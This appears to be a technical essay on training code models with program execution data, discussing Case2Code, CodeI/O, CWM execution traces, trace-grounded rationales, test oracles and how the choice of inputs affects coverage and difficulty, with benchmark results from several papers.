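
Extra Python accounts for 3 of the 12 points gained on HumanEval. The other 9 points, or 15 of the 164 problems, depend on the prompts. This is good evidence that the functions alone don't explain the improvement.

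It's weaker evidence that the student learned what code does when it runs. Removing the prompts removed the inputs and outputs, but also the function's name, the request to write a function, and the question-and-answer format. HumanEval uses the same format, and many of its descriptions include a few example calls with their results. The student may have learned to write a function that fits a request, which it could do without following the execution. To test this, one could keep the prompts but replace the outputs in them with outputs from other functions. If HumanEval scores stayed high, the format would account for most of the benefit.

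The Case2Code results all measure code writing, which none of the 14 CodeI/O benchmarks test. Li and colleagues left out the code-writing part of the one benchmark that had it. The published scores therefore can't show which dataset is better.

### Predicting every step

CWM, Meta's model trained on execution traces, writes them with special markers between the parts. With words in place of the markers, the trace of `grow(3)` looks like this:

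```
call    {"x": "3"}    def grow(x):
line    {"x": ".."}   while x < 10:
line    {"x": ".."}   x = x * 2
line    {"x": "6"}    while x < 10:
line    {"x": ".."}   x = x * 2
line    {"x": "12"}   while x < 10:
line    {"x": ".."}   return x
return                return x       "12"
```

Each row shows the variables just before the line on the right runs, and two dots mean a value hasn't changed since the previous row. The student has to predict both the values and which line runs next. For example, after the row with 12, it has to predict that the loop is over.

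Besides the 120 million traced functions, the training data included traces from the tests of real software projects. It also included three million recordings of a model editing files and running commands to fix bugs. According to *CWM*, these traces and recordings made up 30% of a five-trillion-token stage in the middle of training.

The CWM team measured the effect of each kind of data on smaller models with eight billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same first six trillion tokens and differed only in the mix for the last trillion. The team used CRUXEval to measure execution and, after further fine-tuning, SWE-bench Verified to measure programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from software projects for a model to fix. "Pull requests" in the table are changes that programmers proposed to a project.

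| Data added for the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval, outputs | CRUXEval, inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and bug-fixing recordings | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

In the cleanest comparison available of what traces teach, adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by 6, but did not improve the model's ability to fix real software. Adding recordings of bug fixing hardly changed output prediction but raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by almost four points.

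Writing out a trace also takes fewer tokens than reasoning in ordinary language. The finished CWM got 87.7% of CRUXEval outputs right by writing out a full trace, which took 497 tokens on average. With free reasoning in ordinary language, it got 94.3% right but used 1,164 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate, at 87.3% against 83.3% for reasoning. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics raised the accuracy of reasoning by 11 points and left that of traces almost unchanged.

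### Where code world models fail

Models like CWM, which predict how each line changes a program's variables, are called code world models. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that CWM's mistakes disproportionately involve text strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. The CRUXEval problem that GPT-4 got wrong, about removing letters from the end of a word, also involves a string.

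To test whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani nested simple functions so that each worked on the result of the one before. With five functions that handled numbers, lists or other non-string data, CWM was right in all 70 tests. With string functions, it was right 75% of the time for two functions and 25% for five. It had been right about 95% of the time on each string function alone, which would give about 79% for five in a row if the mistakes were independent.

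Rahmani attributes the errors to the fact that the model receives text as tokens rather than individual characters. The same characters can be split into different tokens depending on what surrounds them. The separator "-." is a single token, but that token isn't among the tokens for "a-.-.b", so a model asked to split the text at "-." has no matching token to find. Each string operation can change the tokens again, which would explain why the errors build up so fast. The experiments fit this explanation, but they don't test it against a model that reads single characters.

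Long runs cause a different problem. Rahmani tested CWM on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, for up to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because CWM predicted the wrong next line, which made every later value wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left only the values to predict, CWM was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. Trace length is also a limit, because some loops used up the 8,000 tokens allowed before the program had finished.

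### Traces retold in ordinary language

A description of a trace in words can be shorter than the trace, because it can sum up a long loop in one sentence. *SemCoder* (2024) introduced an earlier model trained on such descriptions. When it had to answer without reasoning, the model got 47.9% of CRUXEval outputs right, against 43.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, which is the same size, but it scored lower than DeepSeek-Coder on another execution test (38.0% against 44.5%).

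Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used the idea on a much larger scale in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. They traced about 30 million functions and had Qwen3-32B turn the traces into step-by-step explanations. They discarded any explanation that ended in a different output from the real run, which left about 80 million explanations. Because this filter checked only the final output, the explanations that passed could still misstate intermediate steps that the interpreter had recorded correctly.

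Maimon and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics and programming data, with and without these explanations. The explanations raised the three-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval output prediction from 37.5% to 68.0%, and the seven-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 75.5%. They found no loss on ordinary programming tests.

They then added reinforcement learning on about 143,000 output-prediction problems, made from model-written programs for programming contests. The explanations still helped, but less than before. On programs for one set of contest problems, the larger model predicted 77.3% of the outputs correctly with the explanations and 71.8% without them, while the smaller model predicted 59.4% and 45.9%. A stronger student can apparently learn more of the skill from the reward alone.

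The model then used this ability to write code. Contest problems come with a few public tests, each with an input and the expected output. The model writes several solutions, predicts what each would print on the public tests, and submits the one predicted to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct solutions by 2 to 8 percentage points over a single attempt.

In a second version, the model writes one solution, predicts its outputs, and then decides whether to submit it or fix it. Maimon and colleagues trained one copy of CWM to do this, and another only to solve contest problems in a single attempt. On one set of problems, the single-attempt model solved 60.8%. The self-checking model got 57.8% right at first. Its revisions then repaired 10.4% of its solutions and broke 5.0%, which raised its score to 63.2%, 2.4 points above the single-attempt model. It wrote an average of 3.3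 solutions per problem and simulated the tests in between.

Models without this training did worse when they used the same procedure. The share of problems that Qwen3-32B solved fell by 10.6 points on one set and 20.1 on the other, because it often predicted the wrong outputs and ignored the feedback. The self-checking CWM also solved more problems with real test runs (65.3%) than with simulated ones (63.2%). Simulation is more useful where running the code is slow or impossible, but Maimon and colleagues tested it only on single-file contest programs, and it still does poorly on calculations such as multiplying large numbers.

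## What running the program guarantees, and what it does not

Shao and colleagues argue that the correctness of the Case2Code data doesn't depend on how capable the models behind it are. A weak input writer can still make the data less useful, as they found when a larger model's inputs proved better for training, but it shouldn't be able to make the answers wrong. For this to hold, four things have to be true:

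1. The program returns the same output every time it runs on the same input.
2. The program finishes.
3. The pipeline can write the output down as text without changing it.
4. The output is the right answer to the question in the student's prompt.

### Programs that vary from run to run

If a function rolls a die, the best a student can learn is to give each of the six numbers a probability of 1/6. If the developers score the student on matching the recorded number, it will still fail five times out of six.

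Excluding programs that import a random number library helps, but Python has other sources of variation. This function removes repeated words from a list and imports nothing:

```
def unique(words):
    return list(set(words))
```

A set in Python has no fixed order. Python stores each word in a set according to a number called a hash, and by default it calculates the hashes of text differently each time it starts. A function that lists the words in a set can therefore return "red" before "blue" in one run and after it in the next. A function that works out someone's age from their date of birth has a similar problem, because it uses the current date. Its output might be 30 when the developers run it and 31 by the time anyone trains on the record.

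Running every program several times, as CodeTrace did, would expose the changing order of the words, provided that Python restarts between runs and uses new hashes. Exposing the dependence on the date would also require changing the computer's clock.

### Programs that don't finish

The function `grow` from the previous section doubles a number until it reaches at least 10. Given 0, it runs forever, because doubling 0 gives 0. A pipeline with a time limit stops the run and drops the record, so no false answer enters the data. But the data also has no examples where the correct answer is that the program never finishes. A student trained on it may well predict a number for `grow(0)`.

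Running a function can produce a real error that comes from the interpreter's settings as much as from the function. By default, Python raises a RecursionError when a function calls itself about a thousand levels deep. Suppose a function adds the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself once for each number. It returns 125,250 for 500 but fails for 5,000, although it would return 12,502,500 with a higher limit. Case2Code keeps errors as long as the results vary, so one record could contain both the sum for 500 and the error for 5,000.

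### Values that are hard to write down

Computers store most decimal fractions as close approximations, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 returns 0.30000000000000004. A student that answers 0.3 has followed the program correctly but doesn't match the recorded output. Maimon and colleagues allow for this in reinforcement learning by counting a number as right if it is within 0.00001 of the recorded value. The student gains 1 point for a right output and loses 1 for a wrong one.

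Ordinary fine-tuning has no such tolerance, so the student trains on every digit. Li and colleagues found that many of their Python-Edu programs involve elaborate calculations with such numbers, which makes them hard to learn from. Those programs supply almost half of the CodeI/O examples. Leaving them out lowered the Qwen student's average score only from 57.2 to 57.0, while training on a random half of the dataset lowered it to 56.7. The student seems to learn little from the interpreter's answers to these calculations, even though they are correct.

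Other outputs have no natural written form. If a programmer defines a type called `Point` and doesn't specify how to display it, Python prints something like `<__main__.Point object at 0x7f3a5c1d2e50>`. The long number is a memory address, which can change from run to run, and the point's coordinates don't appear.

Li and colleagues avoid this by accepting only values that fit JSON, a standard text format for data. JSON still changes some values, such as Python tuples (sequences that a program can't alter), which it turns into lists.

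Case2Code's sample prompts show each output as text in quotation marks, such as "(5, 0, 4)" for a function that finds palindromes. This could be a tuple of three numbers or a string of nine characters. When Shao and colleagues tested models that hadn't trained on Case2Code, they added an instruction to keep the output's original type rather than convert it to a string.

### What a program does and what its author meant

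The following function has a bug. The description in its second line is correct, but the operator `//` divides and then rounds down:

```
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of the numbers."""
    return sum(numbers) // len(numbers)
```

Suppose a buggy function called `average` returns 1 for the list [1, 2], whose mean is 1.5. Whether 1 is a correct answer depends on the prompt. If the prompt shows the code and asks what it returns, 1 is correct. If the prompt gives only a description of the function, the answer should be 1.5. If the prompt gives the input and output and asks for a program, the buggy function is a valid response because it turns [1, 2] into 1, but the student learns to write this bug in functions called `average`.

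Shao and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest for their own task, which is to write a function that reproduces some examples. The original function does this because running it produced the examples, even if the inputs miss one of its branches.

The claim is weaker for a dataset like CodeI/O, where the prompt contains both the code and a model-written question about it, because the two can disagree. In the road example that Li and colleagues print in full, the question asks for a vehicle's speed and displacement "at each time point", and the input script supplies ten time points. The function returns only nine speeds and nine displacements because its loop starts at the second point. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the question, the script and the function, so the mismatch came from a model, and running the code reproduced it. A student that sees the code can work out that the answer has nine of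 each, but Li and colleagues also trained a student on prompts without the code, and that student would have no way to know this.

People make such mistakes too. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) describes one in jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. Its class `Safelist` holds the page elements and attributes that a program treats as safe. The comment above one piece of code reads "Deep copy an existing Safelist to a new Safelist", so the copy should be fully independent of the original. But the two lists shared some of their contents, so adding an attribute to the original also made it safe in the copy. A pipeline that ran this code would accurately record that the copy accepts the new attribute, even though the comment implies that it shouldn't.

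Software testers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is the part of a test that determines whether an output is right. Tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop make oracles by running the current version of a program and storing what it returns, much as a pipeline makes a program record. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nexus* that these oracles can reveal when a later version behaves differently, but not whether the current version is right.

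A model can try to infer what a program's author meant it to do. Bodicoat and colleagues took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposed it, and removed the checks from the tests. They asked two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, to write new checks without telling them that the code had a bug. A check counted as accurate if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. On average, 41% of the checks were accurate when the models saw only the test, and 54% when they also saw the whole class containing the bug.

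### How often models get outputs wrong

Even with these exceptions, there is good reason to get the outputs by running the program. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the task descriptions in seven programming benchmarks, each test with an input and the expected output. They then sorted the incorrect tests by cause, by hand. On six of the benchmarks, wrong outputs caused 80% to 91% of the faults, and invalid or illogical inputs caused the rest. On the seventh, they found no faulty inputs.

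The paper gives no counts, so these percentages may come from small samples. The HumanEval figure of 88.89% could be as few as eight tests out of nine. The percentages also don't show how often the model was wrong overall.

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues fixed 20 inputs for each task, asked models for the expected outputs, and checked the answers by running the benchmark's own solution. GPT-4.1-nano was right 72% of the time on HumanEval, 31% on LiveCodeBench (a set of contest problems), and 14% on ULT (a benchmark designed for test writing). The somewhat larger GPT-4.1-mini was right 80%, 46% and 20% of the time.

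An interpreter running the benchmark's solution makes none of these mistakes. A pipeline like Case2Code, however, has only the code it found, which may be buggy. Its input writer also sees that code, whereas GPT-4.1-nano saw only descriptions, so the two may make different mistakes. Still, if a model had to supply either the input or the output of each pair, these results favour having it supply the input.

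Nexus, the paper's proposed method, uses execution to get closer to the intended output. Four copies of a model, each with a different role, discuss what the output should be. A model then writes its own solution from the description, runs the proposed tests on it, and revises the tests that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini, Nexus raised accuracy to 94% on HumanEval but only to 23% on ULT. The model's solution is also a guess at what the description means, so a wrong test can pass if the test and the solution contain the same misunderstanding.

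### Rationales that end in a wrong answer

Running a program produces outputs and traces, but not explanations of them in ordinary language. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the explanations in CodeI/O, and about half of them end in a wrong answer. After the second attempts in CodeI/O++, more than 40% still do.

When Li and colleagues removed the wrong rationales from CodeI/O and trained the Qwen student on the rest, its average score fell slightly. They also tried replacing each wrong rationale with only the correct answer. GPQA, in the last column, is a test of 448 difficult science questions.

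| Training data | Examples (millions) | Average of 14 tests | CRUXEval, outputs | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rationales | 3.52 | 57.2 | 64.9 | 43.3 |
| Random half | 1.59 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 42.9 |
| Wrong rationales removed | 1.79 | 56.5 | 66.6 | 39.1 |
| Wrong rationales replaced by answers | 3.52 | 56.6 | 67.6 | 42.4 |

Most of the loss probably comes from having less data. Removing the wrong rationales halves the dataset, and the student did about as well on a random half. The small gap between the two results comes entirely from GPQA. On the other 13 tests, the student averages 57.8 with either half. So the wrong rationales didn't help the student, but it also didn't benefit overall from training only on rationales with correct final answers.

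Li and colleagues suggest that filtering reduces the variety of the data. DeepSeek-V2.5 presumably fails more often on difficult programs, so removing its failures would leave a larger share of easy programs. The loss of harder examples could then cancel out any benefit from cleaner reasoning.

A wrong answer may do little damage. In a rationale of 300 tokens, the final answer may be only one or two tokens. If the teacher chose a sensible method but slipped in the arithmetic, most of the text is still worth learning from. Conversely, a filter on the final answer keeps lucky guesses.

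Replacing wrong rationales with bare answers gave the best score for predicting outputs, 67.6, but a lower average than keeping the wrong rationales. The correct answers seem to have helped with output prediction, while the other tests depended more on examples of reasoning.

The half-point gain from adding corrections, as CodeI/O++ does, may not be reliable. When Li and colleagues used Tulu 3, a public set of instructions and responses, for the second stage of training, the student averaged 50.0 with CodeI/O, 49.7 with CodeI/O++, and 48.1 with neither. They also tried a second round of corrections, but DeepSeek-V2.5 often repeated the same wrong reasoning, and the Qwen student got slightly worse.

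### Rationales written from the execution trace

Testing whether correct reasoning matters would require keeping the same programs and changing only the rationales. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) came close to this in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*. They took the Python-Edu programs, questions and inputs that Li and colleagues had prepared, and ran each program with a tool that records every line executed and every change in a variable. They dropped runs that failed, took more than five seconds or produced more than 300 lines of trace. They then used Qwen3-32B to turn each remaining trace into a rationale in ordinary language.

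One of their traces comes from a function that writes a number in base 7. Given 100, the function divides by 7 and calls itself with 14, then with 2. The last call returns "2", and the earlier calls append the remainders 0 and 2 to make "20" and then "202". The model that writes the rationale sees all these values and is instructed to use them exactly, write no code, and pretend that it is solving the problem without the trace.

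For comparison, Jung and colleagues had the same Qwen3-32B write rationales by CodeI/O's method, from the code and input alone. They used one model to check whether the final outputs were right and another, OpenAI's o3, to look for errors in the steps of 200 samples:

| Rationales | Right final output | No errors found in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| CodeI/O's method | 87.3% | 73.0% |
| Written from the trace | 98.3% | 91.5% |

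One rationale written without a trace was supposed to list the ways to arrange the letters of "hrf". It included "rhn", though "hrf" has no n, and then gave the correct final list. A filter on the final answer would have kept this rationale. Rationales written from a trace contain fewer such errors, but the model can still misreport a correct trace, and o3 found errors in 8.5% of them.

Jung and colleagues made about 15,000 examples and used them to fine-tune two smaller Qwen3 models. The scores below are averages over seven tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning:

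| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Writing the program | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| Raw traces | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CodeI/O's method | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Rationales written from the trace | 58.5 | 61.5 |

Most of the larger model's advantage over CodeI/O's method comes from one coding test, on which it scored 58.2 against 37.1. On the other six tests, the average difference is less than a point.

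The students trained on these rationales also wrote shorter answers. On LiveBench, a broad benchmark, the smaller student's answers averaged 7,068 tokens, compared with 7,684 after training with CodeI/O's method and 8,804 without further training. For the larger student, the figures were 6,289, 7,362 and 9,030. Fewer answers hit the length limit, which models usually reach by repeating themselves or continually rechecking their work.

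Training on the raw traces made the student models much worse, even though the traces were the most accurate data of all. The smaller student's score on LiveBench mathematics fell from 59.5 to 3.1. Meta also trained CWM on traces without this kind of harm, but mixed them with a great deal of other text. Jung and colleagues trained their students only on traces at this stage, and the students probably stopped reasoning in words.

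These results suggest that correct reasoning helps when filtering hasn't removed the harder programs. But the student could be learning from the style, because a model that can see the trace may also write more directly. The teacher was also much better than DeepSeek-V2.5, so CodeI/O's method produced fewer errors to begin with.

Writing from a trace doesn't help with input prediction, and it can also leave out steps the student needs. The trace gives the model every value, so the model can state the product of two large numbers without showing how to multiply them. A student that learns to do the same may have to guess the product when it has no trace.

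*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by having Qwen2.5-72B explain a program's execution step by step and, for algorithmic tasks, list the values of variables along the way. The developers compare these values with the real ones and discard any explanation that doesn't match. This filter is stricter than checking the final answer, but it may also remove more of the difficult programs. Explanations of programs that work on large graphs often exceed tens of thousands of tokens.

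## How the choice of inputs limits what can be learned

Running a program gives the right output for each input tried, but no information about other inputs. In most pipelines a model writes the inputs, or the script that generates them. That model therefore influences which parts of the program's behaviour appear in the student's training data, even if the interpreter supplies every output.

### Validity, coverage and difficulty

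An input is valid if the program accepts it and returns a result. The function `limit`, which restricts a number to the range 0 to 100, accepts 250 but fails on "a". Coverage is the share of the code that the inputs cause to run. It can be counted in lines or in branches, the routes a program can take at a condition. The inputs 3, 250 and -5 cover all of `limit`. Difficulty is how much work it takes to predict the result. `limit` is easy to predict for any input because it makes at most two comparisons, but a sorting function is much harder to follow for 500 items than for three.

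Valid inputs can still cover very little of a program's code. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long calculations, gives the example of a function that searches for a path through a grid of numbers. The function first checks the two cells next to the starting corner and returns -1 if both are above 1. A badly written script produced only grids that stopped the function at this check, so most of the code never ran. This can easily happen by chance. If every cell holds a random whole number from 0 to 100, both cells are above 1 about 96% of the time, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the function will stop at the check on all of ten random grids.

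A program can also accept inputs that make no sense. A function that turns a month's number into a season might return "winter" for month 13. In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a problem description and write code that checks whether inputs are permitted and outputs are correct. They classified the mistakes of two models, and wrong types and ranges together accounted for 48% of failed test cases for one and 54% for the other. A model writing inputs usually sees the program itself, which should make the types easier to infer, but the intended range isn't always clear from the code.

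Keeping only valid inputs can lower coverage, because many programs contain code that rejects invalid ones. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes a test of a library that checks email addresses. Most of the generated addresses were valid, so they never reached the code that handles invalid ones. A pipeline that drops every input that causes an error also loses coverage of such code.

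### What happens when the inputs miss a branch

Suppose each input has a probability $p$ of reaching a rare branch, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ inputs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, this is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Getting it below 5% takes 299 inputs.

Inputs from a model are rarely independent. For Case2Code, Shao and colleagues generated inputs with a model at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps its output close to the most probable words. The worked example in their prompt also counts from 1 to 10. If the first input is a small round number, the next nine probably are too. Ten such inputs may reach fewer of a program's branches than ten independent ones.

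In program induction, if no input reaches a branch, the examples give no evidence for that part of the answer. If all the inputs for `limit` lie between 0 and 100, every output equals its input, and the examples fit a function that is just `return x`. But the training response is still the original code, so fine-tuning makes its two comparisons more probable even though no example supports them. The student can learn that real functions often contain such checks, and the name `limit` may be a hint, but it can only guess the numbers 0 and 100. A student that trains on many records like this may learn to add conditions that the examples don't support.

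Shao and colleagues show the student only a random selection of each function's input-output pairs, so the prompt can omit a branch that the record covers. The record for `limit` has five pairs, and only the one for 250 reveals the upper bound. A prompt with three of the five omits that pair 40% of the time.

Missed branches do less harm in output prediction, where the student sees the code. The student learns nothing false about a missed branch, but it gets no practice at following it. The number of pairs per program matters here too. The example script for `limit` draws whole numbers from -100 to 200, so about a third of its inputs take each of the three routes through the function. Ten inputs reach all three routes 95% of the time, but three inputs do so only 22%. Li and colleagues used at most three inputs for each file from their in-house collection.

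Tests of the student can miss the same branches as its training data. The benchmark in *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) gives a model random examples of what a function does and then tests the model's program on a second random set. A branch rare enough to be missing from the examples will often be missing from the test too, so a program without that branch can get full marks.

Average coverage is fairly high for short programs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports on inputs for contest problems with four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. Between 85% and 90% of the first ten inputs per problem were valid. They covered 92% to 94% of the lines and 87% to 89% of the branches in the programs under test. But the uncovered branches are likely to include the rare cases, which are the hardest to infer without an example.

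### Why full coverage isn't enough

One sample prompt from Shao and colleagues has valid inputs and complete coverage but still doesn't determine the program. The function takes text and a position, and finds the longest palindrome centred there. For "racecar" and the middle letter, it returns the length 7 and the positions of the first and last letters. For "hello" and the first "l", it returns the length 1, because the letters on either side differ.

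The prompt's ten inputs together run every line of the function, but in all ten the palindrome is either the whole text or a single letter. A much simpler program also fits them all. It returns the whole text if the text reads the same backwards, and the single letter otherwise. The input "xabay" with the middle position would have ruled this program out, because the correct answer is "aba".

An input $x$ separates two programs $p$ and $p'$ if $p(x) \neq p'(x)$. For program induction, the most valuable inputs separate the original program from plausible wrong ones. Coverage is only a rough guide to which inputs do this, and it stops being informative once most sets of inputs reach the maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the median line coverage was 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt, so it couldn't be used to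 rank them.

Some of a program's behaviour doesn't appear in its outputs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test can run every line and check the sorted result without checking whether the original changed. A record of the program's runs that stores only the returned values also misses any change to the original, whatever the inputs are.

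### Case2Code's comparison of input writers

Shao and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with InternLM2-7B as input writers by fine-tuning InternLM2-7B on each one's dataset, mixed with instructions. The two fine-tuned models reached comparable scores, although the Llama dataset had only 700,000 examples, against 1.3 million in the other, and took 4.5 times as much computing to produce. Shao and colleagues conclude that the choice of input writer affects the quality of the data, and they recommend a strong one to developers with the resources to use one.

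This comparison changed both the model that wrote the inputs and the number of examples, so it can't show whether the larger model's inputs were better, or by how much. Testing this would require a third student, trained on 700,000 examples with inputs from the smaller model. If it matched the other two, the choice of input writer would have made no difference.

The length of training makes the result harder to interpret. Every student trained for 5,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, or 320,000 sequences in total, and a quarter of the mixture was ordinary instructions. If each sequence held one example, neither student saw its whole dataset, so the extra 600,000 examples could hardly have helped, and similar scores would suggest that the inputs were about equally good. If the developers packed several short examples into each sequence, as is common, the students may have seen all their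 data, and the larger model's inputs were probably more useful.

Using a smaller model to write more inputs might also have covered more branches. With the computing that Llama 3 70B used on each function, InternLM2-7B could have written about 90 inputs instead of ten. If those inputs were independent, the chance of missing a branch with $p = 0.01$ would fall from 90% to 40%. In practice the gain would be smaller unless the developers also changed the prompt or raised the temperature, because many of the extra inputs would resemble the first ten.

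### Testing inputs on wrong programs

Programming contests offer a more direct way to measure the quality of inputs, because contest sites can judge whether a submitted program is right. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used these judgements to check their tests for contest problems. For each problem, GPT-4o first wrote ten small inputs directly. It then wrote scripts to generate random inputs within the problem's limits or, if the answer had to be something like "yes" or "no", a separate script for each possible answer. Finally, it described flawed solutions and wrote scripts to generate inputs on which they would fail.

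Another model-written program checked that each input obeyed the problem's rules. Solutions by human programmers supplied the expected outputs, which He and colleagues kept only where two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Making the tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

The table shows how well each set of inputs separated correct programs from incorrect ones, using programs written by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. A good set accepts nearly all the correct programs (second column), and nearly all the programs it accepts are correct (third and fourth columns).

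| Inputs | Right programs accepted | Accepted programs that are right | The same, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 92.3% | 42.4% | 8.0% |
| Plus random or by-answer scripts | 92.0% | 64.7% | 47.7% |
| Plus scripts aimed at flawed solutions | 91.7% | 79.2% | 55.9% |

The last two columns depend on how many of the programs were wrong, so they don't measure how often each set rejected wrong programs. But on the hardest problems, all three sets accepted 95% of the right programs, so they can be compared. For each right program, the directly written inputs accepted between 11 and 12 wrong ones, and the full set accepted 0.8. The scripts therefore caught about 93% of the wrong programs that the directly written inputs had accepted.

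Not all of this improvement would carry over to program records, because a slow program and a fast one that return the same results would have identical records. About 30% of the wrong programs that models wrote were too slow, and only large or unusual inputs expose them. One such program runs quickly on random trees but takes far too long when every node has a single child.

Better inputs also helped when He and colleagues used the tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with their own tests and once with tests from TACO, an earlier dataset. On 105 new problems, the model solved 38.5% in a single attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with He and colleagues' tests. These differences amount to one or two problems. The gap was wider with ten attempts per problem, when the model solved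 57.1% after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% with He and colleagues' tests.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to search for inputs on which two programs return different results. Given a problem and two proposed solutions, the model can run both on inputs it chooses, look at the results and try again. It then writes a script that produces one input. In reinforcement learning, it gains 1 point if the two results differ, gets nothing if they are the same, and loses 1 point if the input breaks the problem's rules.

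They tested the inputs by having another model write 64 solutions to each problem. They ran all the solutions on the inputs and chose the solution whose output most often matched the most common one. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a randomly chosen solution from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was correct 62.8% of the time. Voting on 512 random inputs raised this to 70.2%, and voting on 512 inputs from the trained model raised it to 74.5%. Random inputs therefore gave more than 60% of the gain. The rest took a lot of computation, because each of the 512 inputs from the trained model required a separate investigation of two programs.

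The search can find errors that a benchmark's own tests miss. In one problem, the goal is to get the highest score by repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a list, where each removal scores the difference between them. Two solutions passed all the benchmark's tests, but a list of only seven numbers was enough to expose an error in one of them. The first returned 159 and the second returned 167, because the second didn't enforce the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when they are removed.

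Ma and colleagues suggest using the same search to compare a program with a trusted reference. In a program record, the original function already provides that reference. A developer could have a student write a function from the recorded pairs, search for an input on which it differs from the original, and add that input to the record. For the palindrome function, this could produce an input like "xabay".

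### How difficult the examples should be

The same program can be easy to follow on one input and very hard on another. Ding and colleagues ran LeetCode solutions on different inputs to make problems of different lengths, measured by the number of lines executed. GPT-5, a model from 2025, was right on 84.2% of runs with 100 to 10,000 lines, 48.3% with up to 100,000 and 27.8% with up to a million. These scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary selection, because the researchers had removed every problem on which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 got all five of the longest runs right.

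The number of lines isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. A program that looks for three numbers adding up to zero may run for a long time before it reports that there are none, but a model can try a few combinations and guess the right answer. A student model trained on many such records could learn to guess instead of following the program.

Another approach is to measure difficulty by how often models succeed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, did this for GURU, a dataset of 92,000 examples for reinforcement learning in six areas. For program execution, they used the Python-Edu part of CodeI/O and cut it down in three steps:

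1. They kept one input-output pair per program, which left 227,000 examples.
2. They took a random sample of about 12,000, because they wanted roughly 10,000 examples at most from each source.
3. They filtered the sample by difficulty, which left 3,700.

Nearly 95% of the 227,000 examples were therefore dropped at random, before anyone had measured their difficulty. In the third step, a weak and a strong Qwen model attempted each example 16 times. Cheng and colleagues dropped an example if the weak model was right at least 15 times, if the strong model was never right, or if the weak model did better than the strong one. They regarded the first group as too easy to learn from, and suspected wrong or ambiguous answers in the other two.

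That suspicion is less plausible for program records, because the interpreter produces the outputs. If a strong model fails 16 times, the calculation may be too long or involve too many decimal places. The example may still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, because a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

The scoring may also have removed good examples of input prediction. Cheng and colleagues reward an answer only if it is identical to the recorded one, so a different input that produces the right output gets no reward. If the difficulty filter used the same rule, it would have treated problems with many correct answers as unusually hard and discarded those for which the strong model never gave the recorded input.

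Training mainly on harder examples can improve one skill while weakening another. Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on either all their mathematics problems or mainly the harder ones. The harder set raised scores on three mathematics tests by 2.8 to 6.3 points but lowered the score on the coding test HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. They did not run the same comparison for program execution, but the result is a reason to keep some easier records in a dataset meant to improve more than one skill.

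### Ways to get better inputs

Generator scripts are inexpensive and can be quite reliable. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 write scripts for LeetCode problems and accepted a script if it produced ten valid inputs in a row that together ran more than 90% of the solution's lines. GPT-5 produced an acceptable script for 94% of the problems. But the remaining lines may handle rare cases, and random numbers seldom meet an exact condition. If a branch runs only when two numbers from 1 to 1,000 are equal, ten random pairs will miss it 99% of the time. Separate scripts for special cases help, as He and colleagues found, but the model has to identify those cases first.

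Many fuzzers change inputs at random and keep the changes that reach new code. They can find cases that nobody thought of, but they need many runs. They also have trouble with complicated input formats, and they produce text that no user would type. Adding a model doesn't always help much. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) compares the fuzzer AFL++ with a version in which a model proposes the changes. On a library for displaying fonts, AFL++ reached 38.7% of the branches in four hours, and the version with a model reached 39.5%. A developer with a million functions can spend only seconds on each, which is more likely to be enough for a short function than for a library of this size.

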